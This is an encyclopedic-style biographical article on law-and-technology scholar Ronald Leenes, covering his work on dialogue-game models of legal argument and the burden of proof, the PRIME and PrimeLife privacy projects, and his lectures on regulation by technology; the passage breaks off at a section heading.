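# Ronald Leenes: from modelling legal argument to regulation by technology

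## Career in outline and early work on legal argument at Twente, to 2004

Ronald Leenes (born 1964) is a Dutch scholar of law and technology, and full professor in regulation by technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He began with computer models of legal argument and later turned to privacy, robots and the use of technology as a means of steering what people do. Leenes's *Regulating the new* (2026), a textbook for master's students of law, draws on more than three decades in the field. The main dates of his career, with those of his directorship as Tilburg University gives them, are:

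- 1998: doctorate at the University of Twente in Enschede, where he was still working in 2001
- 2004: move to Tilburg
- 16 April 2010: inaugural lecture as professor of regulation by technology, which Leenes (2010) published as *Harde lessen* ("Hard lessons")
- September 2015 to February 2022: director of the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT)

### Legal informatics and regulation by technology

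Legal informatics, in Dutch *rechtsinformatica*, is the study of how computers can represent, support or carry out legal work. It includes the research field of AI and law, whose literature goes back at least to 1970, when Buchanan and Headrick published an article on artificial intelligence and legal reasoning in the *Stanford Law Review*. The field typically produces legal knowledge systems, which are programs that apply stored legal rules to the facts of a case or support people who argue about them. In the simplest design, a specialist writes out a statute as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this consequence follows", a user types in the facts, and the program derives the answer. Zheng and Verheij, in *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, call this rule-based reasoning. They distinguish it from case-based reasoning, which applies the decision in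 a precedent to an analogous new case, and from reasoning with arguments, which is the subject of Leenes's early work.

His later chair concerns a different relation between law and machines, regulation by technology, in which a government uses a device itself to steer people. Lawyers call this techno-regulation. For example, a government can require lorries to have a speed limiter, which a driver cannot disobey the way he can a speed limit sign. Regulation of technology, by contrast, means making rules about devices and the people who build or use them, such as a limit on aircraft noise.

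### The thesis of 1998

At Twente, Leenes worked in the Faculty of Public Administration and Public Policy. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Hercules of Karneades* ("Hercules or Carneades"), in Dutch under the supervision of Dick Ruiter and Jaap Hage. According to its subtitle, the thesis is about hard cases in law and legal informatics. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's name for an imaginary superhuman judge who can find the right answer to any legal question. Carneades was a Greek sceptic who, according to ancient sources, argued in favour of justice in Rome one day and against it the next. Presumably, the choice in the title is between finding an answer that already exists and reaching one through argument on both sides.

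Leenes's thesis examines the Dutch civil summons procedure in detail to make dialogue games more realistic, as he later explained in *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* (2001). A dialogue game is a formal model of argument in which players make permitted moves, such as claiming, questioning and withdrawing. The summons procedure suited this purpose because it is a dialogue between two parties before a fairly passive court, which does not look for facts itself as a criminal court might. Leenes also regarded the procedure as purely procedural in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, meaning nobody can determine the court's decision without going through it. He had already defended a general version of that idea with two colleagues.

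### Hard cases and the procedural view of law

In *Hard cases*, Hage, Leenes and Lodder (1994; some catalogues give 1993) attacked an assumption behind many legal knowledge systems of the time, that the law and the facts together already contain the conclusion and reasoning only brings it out. On this view, which might be called the logical view, whether a defendant owes damages is settled before anyone argues the case, and the argument either reaches the right result or misses it. A program built on this view needs only premises and an inference engine.

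The three authors hold that whether a legal conclusion is true depends on the reasoning process that led to it. In critical cases this process is an adversarial procedure, and the course of the argument determines the conclusion. Leenes gave his plainest explanation of this view in 2001. He treated applying a rule as an act that someone may or may not perform. A judge can decline to apply a rule whose conditions are met because applying it would go against its purpose, and can apply another rule by analogy even though its conditions are not met. Similarly, an argument that would win a case in principle does not help a party unless someone brings it forward.

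To model this, the authors used a dialogue version of Reason Based Logic, a formal system that Hage and Bart Verheij developed. In ordinary logic, a rule's conclusion follows whenever its conditions hold. In Reason Based Logic, applying the rule gives only a reason for the conclusion, and other rules may give reasons against it. The conclusion follows if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against. Suppose a tenant has stopped paying rent because the roof leaks. The duty to pay rent is a reason to order payment, and the landlord's failure to make repairs is a reason to refuse. The logic does not determine which reason outweighs the other, so one party can make a statement about this and the other can dispute it.

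Hage, Leenes and Lodder call a case hard when at least one party has to make a move that the rules of the procedure did not dictate. In an easy case, the rules and the parties' earlier concessions determine what each must do next. For example, someone who has granted the rule and the facts must grant the result. Hardness therefore depends on how the dispute runs, and the same facts could make an easy case between two people who agree about a rule and a hard case between two who do not. Other researchers distinguish hard cases from easy ones differently. Gardner drew on jurisprudence in an early book on AI and legal reasoning, and Zheng, Grossi and Verheij (2021), in *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions*, built a formal theory around decisions based on earlier cases.

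A legal knowledge system designed on the procedural view would record what each party has claimed and conceded, check whether the next move is permitted, and work out which statements a party can no longer refuse. The parties would supply the arguments themselves, and the system would not calculate a verdict.

Hage and colleagues applied their framework to a real Dutch dispute about post-traumatic neurosis to show the approach's possibilities and shortcomings. They concluded that there is no single set of rules for rational dialogue, because different kinds of dialogue have different rules, and that the rules of legal procedure are as much a part of the law as the rules on damages or contracts. Anyone using their logic therefore still has to add the rules of a particular procedure.

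On the procedural view, the procedure makes the conclusion true, so it is hard to see what lawyers could mean when they say, as they often do, that a court decided a case wrongly. *Law as a pure rhetorical procedure*, a short summary of the paper by Verheij, accepts this consequence in full and describes law in concrete cases as "purely procedural and rhetorical in nature". Leenes took a milder position in 2001, writing that the judge, the dialogue rules and the law together keep the parties inside a space in which all the outcomes are legally correct. A critic can then still say that a court strayed outside that space, but not, as Dworkin's Hercules would have, that only one of the outcomes inside it was right.

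Henry Prakken, a Dutch specialist in formal models of argument, later described a "procedural turn" in AI and law, when researchers came to realise that legal reasoning has to respect the rules of fair and effective procedure as well as those of logic. He credited two papers with beginning the turn, Thomas Gordon's of 1993 and the hard cases paper by Hage, Leenes and Lodder. Trevor Bench-Capon, in his introduction to a 2022 anniversary issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, singled out Gordon's paper as the landmark on modelling procedures through dialogue, but added that dialogues were also central to the hard cases paper. In the same year Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Thirty years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, included the hard cases paper among the landmarks of the journal's first decade, with a commentary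 by Verheij.

### Who has to prove what

In 2001 Leenes took one procedure and examined whether existing dialogue games fit its rules on the burden of proof, the duty to support a disputed statement or have it disregarded. Any dialogue game needs a rule about this, because when one player doubts another's claim, the claim must count as true or false by default until someone shows otherwise. Most games used a simple rule that whoever makes a claim must defend it on request.

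DiaLaw, a program by Arno Lodder, the third author of the hard cases paper, works this way. It has two players, who can each claim a statement, question the other player's claim, accept it, or withdraw a claim of their own. The program keeps a list of each player's commitments, adding a statement when the player claims or accepts it and removing it when the player withdraws it. In an example that Leenes borrows from Lodder, Bert claims that O.J. is a murderer. Ernie questions this, so Bert has to justify it, which he does by claiming that O.J. shot his former wife. Ernie accepts this second claim. The example assumes that Ernie is already committed to the rule that whoever shoots a person is a murderer, and cannot challenge it, though neither player mentions it. The program therefore forces Ernie to accept that O.J. is a murderer, and Bert wins.

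Ernie gives in quickly here, but DiaLaw's rules do not require it. A player may ask for the justification of a statement even when he is already committed to it. Leenes saw that this could lead to an infinite regress, in which a stubborn Ernie questions each ground that Bert offers, then the ground for that ground. A game ends only when both players are committed to the opening thesis or the player who proposed it withdraws it. If neither happens, the players are deadlocked, because DiaLaw has no judge to make a binding decision. In real disputes, a party without the burden of proof could abuse this by repeatedly asking for more justification to stall the other side, since proof takes time and money and may fail.

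The two other games that Leenes examined partly remedy this. Bench-Capon's Toulmin Dialogue Game has a referee and sixteen kinds of move. The moves follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into parts such as the data, the rule that links data to claim (the warrant) and the authority behind that rule (the backing). In one example, Alice claims to have a valid contract with Bob. When he asks why, she names two witnesses who heard him accept her offer, and when he asks what follows from that, she cites the rule that offer and acceptance make a contract. Bob agrees with the rule. The referee then asks whether he wants to rebut the claim, and he replies that he was insane at the time, which would make the contract invalid. He has to support this rebuttal immediately, and he later backs it with a court document. The burden moves to Bob only because he made a new claim. The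 referee passes the turn between the players and closes the game, but cannot decide who ought to prove what.

Gordon's Pleadings Game models the stage of a civil case in which the parties find out what they disagree about. A player can stop the regress by denying a denial, which leaves the issue for trial and prevents the other side from adding further support. But players must concede or deny every claim and can never take back a concession.

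### What a Dutch court does instead

In the summons procedure as Leenes described it in 2001, the parties argue almost entirely on paper. The plaintiff serves a writ and files a statement of claim, and the defendant answers with a defence. The court may then call a hearing to clarify the case and seek a settlement. If the parties do not settle, the plaintiff can file a reply and the defendant a rejoinder, and any further round needs the court's consent. The judge then decides the case based on the file, so an opponent cannot keep asking for reasons forever, and the case has an outcome even if the parties are deadlocked.

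The simple rule also fails at the first move. A Dutch plaintiff has to give facts in support of the claim before anyone has questioned it, and the court will reject a claim with too little support. Too much support is also a risk, because the other side can dispute each additional fact and the plaintiff may fail to prove it. The plaintiff need not supply the legal rule, since the court is supposed to know the law, though in practice both parties argue about which rules apply and how to read them.

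Under what was then Article 177 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a party who relies on the legal consequences of certain facts must prove those facts, unless a special provision or reasonableness calls for a different division of the burden of proof. Who must prove what therefore depends largely on the wording of the Civil Code. In an ordinary claim for damages, the plaintiff must prove an unlawful act, the damage, the causal link between them and the defendant's responsibility for the act, while the defendant must prove any ground of justification.

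Leenes illustrates the exception for special provisions with a 1948 Californian case, *Summers v. Tice*. Two hunters fired at a bird, and shot struck their companion Summers in the eye and lip. Summers could not tell whose gun it came from, and under the default rule he might have gone without compensation for that reason alone. Under article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code, he would only have to show that one of them had hit him. Each hunter would then have to prove that his own shot was not the cause.

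Reasonableness can have a similar effect when one side has much better access to the facts. A doctor can show that a treatment was careful far more easily than a patient can show that it was not, so a judge may place the burden of proof on the doctor. In a 1987 ruling, the Dutch Supreme Court left the burden with the patient but required the doctor to support the denial with enough facts for the patient to argue from. This intermediate position would be hard to represent in a game in which each player either has the burden or does not.

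Some statements need no proof. If both parties accept a fact, the court must accept it too, even if it knows the fact to be false. A fact that nobody contests counts as true, although a party can still challenge it later. Well-known facts need no proof either, but the court decides what is well known. The Supreme Court once held that the danger of yew trees to horses was not a well-known fact, so a man whose yew clippings had killed a horse had been under no duty to dispose of them elsewhere. The case is a reason not to load a list of well-known facts into a game program beforehand. As Leenes points out, if both players in DiaLaw began committed to such facts, neither could ever question them.

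Dutch law also differs from DiaLaw when a defendant answers a claim with its opposite. In DiaLaw, if Ernie had replied that O.J. is not a murderer, Bert could have questioned that statement, and Ernie would have had to prove it. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that defendants do not have to prove facts they put forward only to cast doubt on the plaintiff's. But a judge can order a defendant who has only challenged a claim to prove the opposite. None of the three games allowed this, because players had to prove only what they had committed themselves to.

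Leenes proposed two main repairs. The first was to split up the move of questioning, so that a player could ask for clarification, or ask whether the other side seriously meant to defend a statement, without imposing a burden of proof. The second was an encyclopaedia of the default burden for each provision of the Civil Code. The Code's wording would help in compiling it, because "deemed" normally marks a final presumption and "presumed" marks one that the other side may disprove. In standard contracts, for example, a business may not defend a clause on the statutory black list, but it may try to show that a clause on the grey list is reasonable towards the customer. With such a catalogue, a program could check whether a player has to justify a claim. Judging whether the justification is good enough is much harder for a machine, as Leenes acknowledged. Reasonableness is also an open norm,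 a standard that leaves room for judgment, so the catalogue could give only the starting position.

The comparison makes a good case that the simple games do not match this procedure. It is weaker evidence that a richer game would work, because Leenes left the task of turning the Dutch rules into dialogue rules to later research. Lodder could also have replied that DiaLaw was a general model of legal justification and not a copy of a Dutch court, though that reply is hard to reconcile with the conclusion he had published with Hage and Leenes that no universal set of dialogue rules exists.

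### Models with a judge

Leenes ended his suggestions for further research with Prakken's attempt to model the role of the judge, which he called promising. At the same 2001 conference, in St. Louis, Prakken presented a model that covered much of the judge's task of dividing the burden of proof. It distinguishes commitment from burden of proof. Leenes reports that commitments are about being coherent and the burden of proof is about being right, so a judge can give a party the burden of proving a statement it never committed to. Prakken also showed that the strength an argument needs depends on its purpose. An argument meant to discharge a burden has to defeat the arguments against it outright, while one meant only to stop the other side from discharging its burden has to raise enough doubt.

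Prakken later extended the approach to the role of third parties in procedures for resolving disputes. His model used a logic in which new information can defeat an argument, and it also reflected the fact that someone has to decide explicitly, on legal grounds, who bears the burden of proof. In subsequent work with Giovanni Sartor, he distinguished three things that lawyers call a burden: having to produce evidence on an issue, having to ultimately persuade the judge, and the tactical burden, which is the pressure to answer an argument that would otherwise win. They also let the parties argue about who bears the burden of persuasion. Leenes had asked for something of this kind when he wrote that in law everything is open to discussion, including the rules of procedure.

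Besides modelling legal argument, Leenes did research at Twente on electronic government and electronic voting with Jörgen Svensson. He also edited the proceedings of JURIX 2000, the thirteenth in a series of annual conferences on legal knowledge systems, with Joost Breuker and Radboud Winkels.

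## Tilburg and the European projects on privacy technology, from 2004

In 2004 Leenes left Twente to join the research group of the legal scholar Corien Prins at Tilburg. He wrote in the acknowledgements of his inaugural lecture that it was the only group in the Netherlands for which he would have left Twente. The group was then called CRBI. *Code and privacy; an (im)perfect pair?*, which Leenes wrote with Bert-Jaap Koops, gives their affiliation as the Center for Law, Public Administration and Informatization, which appears to be the group's English name. Prins built the group up into TILT, and Leenes credited her with coaching him from the start. He called Koops his most important sparring partner there.

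His first large subject at Tilburg was personal data. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people the right to see and correct the data organisations held about them, and required organisations to state what they wanted the data for. These rights were hard to use online. A customer who had filled in a web form could not see where the data went next, and usually had to accept the site's terms or leave. PRIME, a European project that began in the year Leenes arrived, addressed what CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes as a widening gap between laws and practices on the networks. Its engineers and lawyers tried to build the rights into software. Technical tools that limit or control the use of personal data are known as privacy-enhancing technologies.

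### "Code" and the slow erosion of privacy

Also in 2004, Leenes and Koops used case studies to examine how far technology regulates people and how this affects their privacy. The American constitutional lawyer Lawrence Lessig had argued in 1999 that software code had already changed people's control over facts about their private lives, and had proposed privacy-enhancing code as a response. Koops and Leenes published their results in a Michigan law review as *'Code' and the Slow Erosion of Privacy* (2005), after a working paper in May of that year.

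The case studies covered criminal investigation, national security, electronic government and commerce. Leenes wrote in 2010 that the two had found much less techno-regulation in them than they had suspected. Telephone tapping was one of the few exceptions, because both the United States and the EU required telecommunications providers to build interception facilities into their equipment. Elsewhere, governments and companies seemed to collect personal data simply because they could, as storage had become cheap and the data looked useful for many purposes.

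One of their examples was web radio. Stations must pay performers and composers for the music they play, and traditional stations use estimates and samples to work out their audience size. But webcasters had to hand over lists of their listeners' IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) and listening times. Radio listeners had always been anonymous, and online they lost this anonymity with hardly any discussion.

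In a companion article, Leenes and Koops called the erosion of privacy an inexorable side effect of technology. They thought a major cause was a reflex to collect as much data as possible, which came from a lack of awareness among developers and users. The web radio case suggests that the process is less inexorable, because a duty to report individual listeners caused the loss of privacy and a duty to report samples would have avoided it. But the case does support one of the remedies in the working paper, where they suggested privacy impact assessments, better control mechanisms and efforts to raise awareness. They also observed that nobody had yet introduced privacy-enhancing technologies on any serious scale.

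### PRIME

PRIME (Privacy and Identity Management for Europe) ran from March 2004 to February 2008. According to W3C's *What is PRIME?* (2005), it had twenty partners and a budget of 16 million euros. Tilburg was one of the partners, and Leenes was the first author of the project's final white paper. *PRIME white paper* (Leenes, Schallaböck and Hansen, 2008) explains the consortium's design through a fictional customer, Alice, who orders a box of white wine from a web shop.

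In an ordinary shop of the time, Alice would give her name, address and credit card details, and probably open an account. The shop would pass her address to a delivery firm and her card details to a payment processor. If she then ordered a wine guide from a bookshop that used the same two firms, the processor would know where she shopped and how much she spent, and the delivery firm would know what she bought.

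With PRIME, Alice starts by revealing as little as possible. She can browse through an anonymising service that hides her IP address, and the shop need only know her by a pseudonym. When she orders, a program on her computer, the PRIME Console, negotiates with the shop's software about which data it may have and for what purposes. Alice has set her preferences in advance. For example, she wants the order confirmation to go to a disposable email address that keeps messages for only an hour. She does not want newsletters unless the shop offers something in return, in which case the Console prompts her to decide.

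The shop has to know that Alice is old enough to buy alcohol, but it does not need her date of birth. She sends a private credential, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement about her is true. Her software derives the credential from a certificate that contains her date of birth and was issued by a body the shop trusts, such as the state. The credential reveals only that she is over eighteen. She can make many such credentials from one certificate, and nobody can link them to each other. She can also hide her address from the shop by sending it encrypted and giving the key only to the delivery firm.

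Alice may also let the shop keep her home address for six months so that it can send her personal offers. PRIME attaches this condition to the address as a "sticky policy", and the shop's software deletes the address on the agreed date. A function called DataTrack on Alice's computer records what she disclosed, to whom, when, under which pseudonym and on what conditions. It also helps her ask what the shop holds about her and request corrections or erasure. If the shop does not use PRIME, DataTrack gives her hints on how to enforce her rights by legal means.

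Pseudonyms could also protect a customer who cheats. In the white paper, a customer known only as Bob13 does not pay for a large shipment. The proposed solution is a trusted third party that knows his real identity and has a contractual duty to reveal it if he breaches the agreement. The third party could arbitrate the dispute first, which would preserve Bob13's privacy if the seller's claim proved unfounded.

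The design still requires Alice to trust the shop. She can browse under one pseudonym and pay under another, but Leenes and colleagues acknowledged that the shop must not secretly connect the two. Deletion has a similar weakness, since a dishonest shop that has read her address can copy it before the software erases the original.

The consortium built and evaluated prototypes with these features, including one for location-based services on mobile phones, but did not intend them as commercial products. By May 2008, Leenes and colleagues considered the underlying techniques relatively clear, but the project had not finished turning them into concepts an ordinary user could understand, such as roles and credentials. The white paper attributes the slow adoption of privacy-enhancing tools partly to low public awareness of the risks. Businesses would install the software only if they saw an advantage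 in it and it worked with their existing systems.

Leenes and colleagues argued that PRIME would make it easier for businesses to comply with the law, reduce their liability if thieves stole data, and possibly give them more accurate customer data. These seem modest gains for a company that profits from detailed profiles. Shops also had little reason to install PRIME while few customers used it, and customers could do little with it until shops installed it.

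### PrimeLife and Clique

The follow-up project, PrimeLife, ran from March 2008 to June 2011 with a budget of about 15 million euros. PRIME had concentrated on disclosing as little data as possible, which does not suit social media, because people join a social network to share things about themselves. They need control over who sees what they share. Leenes, Bibi van den Berg and Joeri de Ruiter made an experimental social network, Clique, to provide that control.

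*Audience Segregation in Social Network Sites* (Van den Berg and Leenes, 2010) took its main idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman. According to Goffman, people play different roles before different audiences and try to keep those audiences apart. For example, a politician who displays authority at work may hide that he is not in charge at home. Van den Berg and Leenes connected this with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy means respecting the norms of the context in which someone shares information.

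Most social networks of the time instead put all of a user's contacts into a single category, friends. Leenes's nephew had 450 friends on the Dutch site Hyves, so a photo he wanted to show his best friends was also visible to his mother. Facebook users averaged about 140 friends, so a post open to friends of friends could reach almost 20,000 people.

Clique had three tools for keeping audiences apart. First, users could sort their contacts into "collections", which they named themselves. Second, they could choose an audience for each item they posted, down to a single line in their profile, and exclude one person from a collection that otherwise had access. By default, a new item went only to the collection that the user had marked as the main audience. Leenes regarded this default as a nudge towards privacy that left all options open. Third, users could create several "faces", which were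 separate profiles on separate tabs, each with its own contacts. Someone who knew a user only through work would not see the private profile.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann had argued that a platform's categories can never capture the complexity of real relationships. Van den Berg and Leenes agreed, but replied that users know their own social circles and can make the categories themselves. They conceded that creating a face was cumbersome, because users had to build a new profile and add their contacts again, and they wondered whether people would think it worthwhile. In *Who Needs Facebook Anyway*, a talk on Clique, Leenes argued that there were only limited options for changing users' behaviour, which makes the design of the site more important.

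Clique went online in March 2010. The team had expected 40 to 60 users, mostly researchers on the project, but press coverage brought in many more. According to PrimeLife's *Final Report on Analysis, Scenarios, Requirements and Concepts, Evaluation Results* (2011), it had about 1,800 users by April 2011. Many of them used collections, but most had only one face. The team had only just added a step-by-step guide to creating more faces.

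Soon after the launch, the team noticed that most users had set nearly all their information to "private", which hid it from everyone else. The team suspected that these users, who were mostly Dutch, took the English word to mean that the site would store their data safely. When the team changed the label to "only visible to me", many users changed their settings, which is good evidence that wording matters. It is harder to tell whether Clique protected anyone's privacy, because the figures have no comparison group and many users had presumably joined because they already cared about privacy.

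PrimeLife also surveyed users of existing networks. For *Audience segregation*, which built on van den Berg and Leenes's paper, Holweg asked Dutch speakers 41 questions online between December 2010 and February 2011. He recruited them through an advertisement on Hyves, requests to 44 universities and colleges, and social media. Of the 1,163 participants, 906 gave usable answers. In the preliminary results, 70.8% wanted to control who could see parts of their profile, but 92.3% were content with the technical means they already had. Of the 709 people counted for a question about sorting contacts into groups, 57% knew they could do this, but only 18.4% did.

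The sample probably contained many students, and people can easily say in a survey that they want more control. The low use of groups is stronger evidence than those answers, and it counts against Clique, whose collections were a more elaborate version of groups. Van den Berg and Leenes could answer that existing versions were badly designed, as they had already complained that Facebook's was very difficult to use.

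Clique's settings protected users from each other but not from the platform, which could still read everything. PrimeLife therefore planned a version that would keep sensitive data on the user's own USB stick. It also built a separate browser extension, Scramble!, which encrypted posts so that only chosen readers could read them. The project released its social software as open source, but acknowledged in its *Project Final Report* that Clique's features would spread only if the platforms adopted them.

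On his Tilburg University page, Leenes writes that he led work packages in PRIME, PrimeLife, ENDORSE, A4Cloud and RoboLaw, a project on robots, but he does not name the work packages. PrimeLife's 2011 report credits the chapter that covers Clique to van den Berg and others, and lists Leenes as one of six authors for a different chapter, on whether readers can trust online content. His part in Clique is clearer from the 2010 paper and from *Privacy in Social Software* (van den Berg, Pötzsch and colleagues, 2011), a chapter he co-wrote for the project's book. In the 2010 paper, he and van den Berg thanked de Ruiter for turning their ideas into a working site.

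### Access rights, ENDORSE and A4Cloud

In 2010 Leenes wanted to take a similar approach to the right of access. Under the Dutch data protection act of the time, people could ask an organisation which data it held about them, but the request and the answer had to go by post. He explained that most companies and public bodies were not keen on these requests because they were not organised to handle them, which also made the requests expensive. Since the data were already in their computers, Leenes suggested that people could send requests electronically and the organisation's systems could reply at once. He gave no figures on how many requests people made or how often they failed.

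An automatic system of this kind must verify who is asking, or it might send someone's data to an impostor. Leenes thought that DigiD, the Dutch government's login, was unsuitable because far too many people had somebody else's login details. The government had paid too little attention to delegation when it introduced DigiD, so people held the logins of their ageing parents, and tax advisers held those of their clients.

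ENDORSE, a European project about to start, would include developing tools for these rights, and TILT was going to research them. Leenes described ENDORSE, PRIME and Clique as techno-regulation that citizens could use to enforce the legislature's norms against others. He saw little reason to worry about its legitimacy as long as the norms in the software stayed within the law and users could see what the software did and why. The first condition is hard to meet where the law is vague, and he and Koops later argued that engineers cannot hardcode privacy law.

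A4Cloud, another European project in which Leenes worked, concerned accountability in cloud computing, where organisations keep personal data on other companies' machines.

Since 2018, Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has made the general idea behind these projects a legal duty, requiring organisations to build data protection into their systems by design and by default. But according to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), an American law review article, privacy law has never been stronger on paper, yet is doing little to slow the growth of surveillance technologies.

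## The chair in regulation by technology and the work on robots, 2010 to 2017

Leenes formally accepted his chair in regulation by technology on 16 April 2010 with a lecture in Dutch, *Harde lessen*, which he subtitled a defence of technology as an instrument of regulation. His chair complemented Koops's chair in the regulation of technology at the same institute.

Leenes spent much of the lecture on definitions because he thought lawyers rarely define regulation. He guessed that the second row of his audience alone could give at least five different definitions.

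### Four ways to slow a car

Leenes started from Lessig's four modalities of regulation, or ways of steering behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, which for Lessig includes software. He illustrated them with a *woonerf*, a Dutch residential street where small children play on the road. A municipality that wants drivers to slow down there can post a 15 km/h limit and fine those who ignore it. It can run a campaign to make fast driving there socially unacceptable, so that neighbours complain to offenders. It can make driving more expensive, as London does with its congestion charge. Or it can build speed bumps, which make speeding uncomfortable and may damage the car, so they enforce the limit and penalise the driver at the same time.

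Leenes found this model elegant but complained that Lessig hardly defined his terms or explained how the instruments work. Andrew Murray and Colin Scott had improved on it in 2002 by treating each modality as a control system that sets a standard, monitors whether behaviour meets it, and corrects behaviour that does not. On the *woonerf*, the sign sets the standard, the police watch for speeding, and the fine is the correction. When a regulator works through design, the device can do all three.

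Leenes adopted Julia Black's definition of regulation, which he changed in his 2026 textbook. Black defined it as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" according to standards or goals, intended to produce a broadly identified outcome. Regulation may involve Murray and Scott's three elements. Under this definition, companies can regulate as well as governments, but regulation must be intentional. Leenes then provisionally defined techno-regulation as the deliberate use of technology to regulate people's behaviour.

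### DVD players, speed bumps and bollards

The media industry had divided the world into regions to link a DVD's price and release date to the place of use. A player bought in the Netherlands would not play a disc coded only for the United States. Leenes counted this as techno-regulation. A DVD player cannot play a vinyl record either, but he called that an intrinsic property of DVD players, since records fall outside the domain of the DVD. CDs were a harder case because they look like DVDs, and whether a player can read them depends on software its designers chose to include or leave out. Leenes was inclined not to count this as techno-regulation either. Region codes, he explained, impose a restriction within the DVD's own domain, on a disc that the machine could play if one bit were different.

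This test depends on who defines the domain. A manufacturer could market its player as one for European discs only, and an American disc would then be outside its domain, just as a CD is. The intention behind the restriction seems a better guide, because the industry used region codes to control what its customers could watch, while a manufacturer might leave out CD software just to save money. Leenes accepted that there was no general line and that one had to judge each device in the context of its manufacture and use.

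He took a further distinction, between regulative and constitutive technology, from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Regulative technology makes the desired behaviour clear but lets people deviate from it, as a speed bump lets a driver cross it too fast. Constitutive technology makes deviation impossible, as a row of bollards does by keeping cars off a pavement. Three pages later, however, Leenes called the speed bump constitutive, in contrast to a road sign. The difference is probably one of degree, depending on how difficult or unpleasant it is to disobey.

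Open norms are hard to build into constitutive technology. Dutch private law relies heavily on standards such as reasonableness, which a judge can apply after the event, considering all the circumstances. A device has to either allow or block an act when someone attempts it. Leenes suggested that software updates might partly compensate for this, because a maker can respond to problems in use much as society responds to court rulings on open norms. But an update only replaces one fixed rule with another, and users cannot compel the maker to issue one the way a litigant can demand a judgment.

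### The legislature's rules and private rules

Leenes saw no essential difference between technology that a legislature uses to enforce an existing rule and its other instruments. The special danger of technology is that the rule may be invisible. Governments must publish laws, but no such requirement automatically applies to technology. Suppose the law obliges internet providers to block certain sites. The user may never learn that a rule exists if the browser shows only a "server not found" error. With a message that the provider has blocked the site for illegal content, he at least knows that someone is regulating him and roughly why.

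Private parties can also build in rules of their own. The director David Lynch, for instance, believed that jumping between scenes spoils a film, so viewers who lost the thread of *Mulholland Drive* on DVD could not skip back to a scene. To ask whether such rules bind anyone legally, Leenes used a CD of his own, the soundtrack of the film *2046*, which he wanted to copy for use in the car. He supposed that the manufacturer had added copy protection and considered three interpretations:

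- The protection enforces licence terms printed on the packaging, so cracking it is a breach of contract.
- The protection is itself the contract term, in technical instead of written form. It is then unclear how a buyer could know the term or agree to it.
- The protection has no contractual force, but another law forbids people to circumvent it.

Dutch copyright law supported the third interpretation. Article 16b allowed people to make a few copies for their own use, but Article 29a made it unlawful to circumvent effective protection. A record company could therefore prevent copying that the law allowed. The government could order rightholders to make private copying possible, and Leenes asked when it should do so.

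It can also be unclear whether a device enforces an old rule or creates a new one. Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses and the poor Black New Yorkers who rode them to the beach. Bernward Joerges replied that American parkways were closed to buses anyway, in which case the bridges only matched an existing ban. Leenes remarked that the bridges regulate behaviour whatever their builders' motives. This is hard to reconcile with his own definition, which requires intention.

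### Deleted books and blocked websites

In 2009 it turned out that Amazon had sold electronic editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without the necessary rights. At the rightholder's demand, it withdrew them from its shop and deleted the copies that customers already had on their Kindle e-readers, although its terms had promised buyers a permanent copy. A publisher that wanted printed books back would have had to persuade the buyers or go to court, but Amazon could delete the e-books by sending a signal. Amazon apologised and said that it would not do this again. Leenes expected more such controversies.

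His main public example was a Dutch filter against child sexual abuse images. The national police gave the large internet providers a list of foreign domain names that it believed offered such material. Under an agreement with the police, the providers blocked these sites and sent visitors to a warning page. Stol and colleagues had concluded in 2008 that the police had no authority to make this agreement and that it was legally invalid. In September 2009 the minister of justice announced that providers and other companies would set up their own body to manage the list. Leenes said that the government was passing the question of legitimacy to the market, and doubted that this dealt with the problem adequately. He also noted a limit to transparency, because publishing the list would help people find the material. But while the list is secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether it includes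 lawful sites.

### Power, legitimacy and moral choice

Lessig had warned that governments and companies would use code to tighten their control over the internet. He still thought it was an open question whether private code should meet public standards, since people demand a debate about public regulation but not about private action. Leenes agreed that private parties may arrange their affairs as they like within the law, and that dissatisfied customers can in principle go elsewhere. But he pointed out that a few companies dominated online services. Apple's iTunes Store had just sold its ten billionth item, and Facebook had more than 400 million users and ways of locking them in.

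His remedy, developed with Prins in 2006, was a duty of care. The legislature would name the interests that a company must protect and leave the company to design the technology in consultation with its users. For copy protection, these interests would include those of users as well as rightholders. The proposal gives the state a reason to intervene and does not require it to write software, but dominant companies would have little reason to listen to users unless the state enforced the duty.

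The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword had also objected that people may not know that technology is steering them, and that doing the right thing means little if nobody can do otherwise. In his example, society accepts a fully automatic car for the sake of safety, but eventually nobody remembers the debate, and the car is simply how people travel. Brownsword concluded that "a fully techno-regulated community is no longer an operative moral community".

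Leenes accepted the first objection and made transparency a condition of legitimate techno-regulation. On the second, he said that he did not know whether he shared Brownsword's pessimism, and he put the matter on his research agenda. That objection has less force against regulative technology such as the speed bump, which leaves the choice intact, than against software, whose nearly absolute enforcement he regarded as one of its attractions. He was enthusiastic about using technology in traffic, where he thought drivers were too slow to react, too stubborn and too antisocial to keep the roads flowing. He concluded that people would learn hard lessons from technology, and he accepted this as long as they understood how it worked and regulators used it carefully.

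Leenes also asked why a chair in regulation by technology belonged in a law faculty. His provisional answer was that techno-regulation raises enough legal questions, including questions about legitimacy, contract and copyright, to be a proper subject for lawyers. He wrote in a footnote that he hoped to give a more definitive answer in his farewell lecture.

A year later, Leenes seemed less inclined to defend techno-regulation. In *Technoregulering* (2011), he objected again to the invisibility of the rules and argued that techno-regulation easily becomes administration or discipline rather than law. Hildebrandt replied in *Technologische en juridische normativiteit*, whose subtitle refers to the shortcomings of the regulatory paradigm, so she was apparently disputing the framework he had taken from Black and others. In *Juridische bescherming 'by design'?* (2010), she had argued for building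 legal protection into digital infrastructure because written and printed law no longer suffices in some cases. She acknowledged many difficulties and referred to his lecture.

### Why engineers cannot hardcode privacy law

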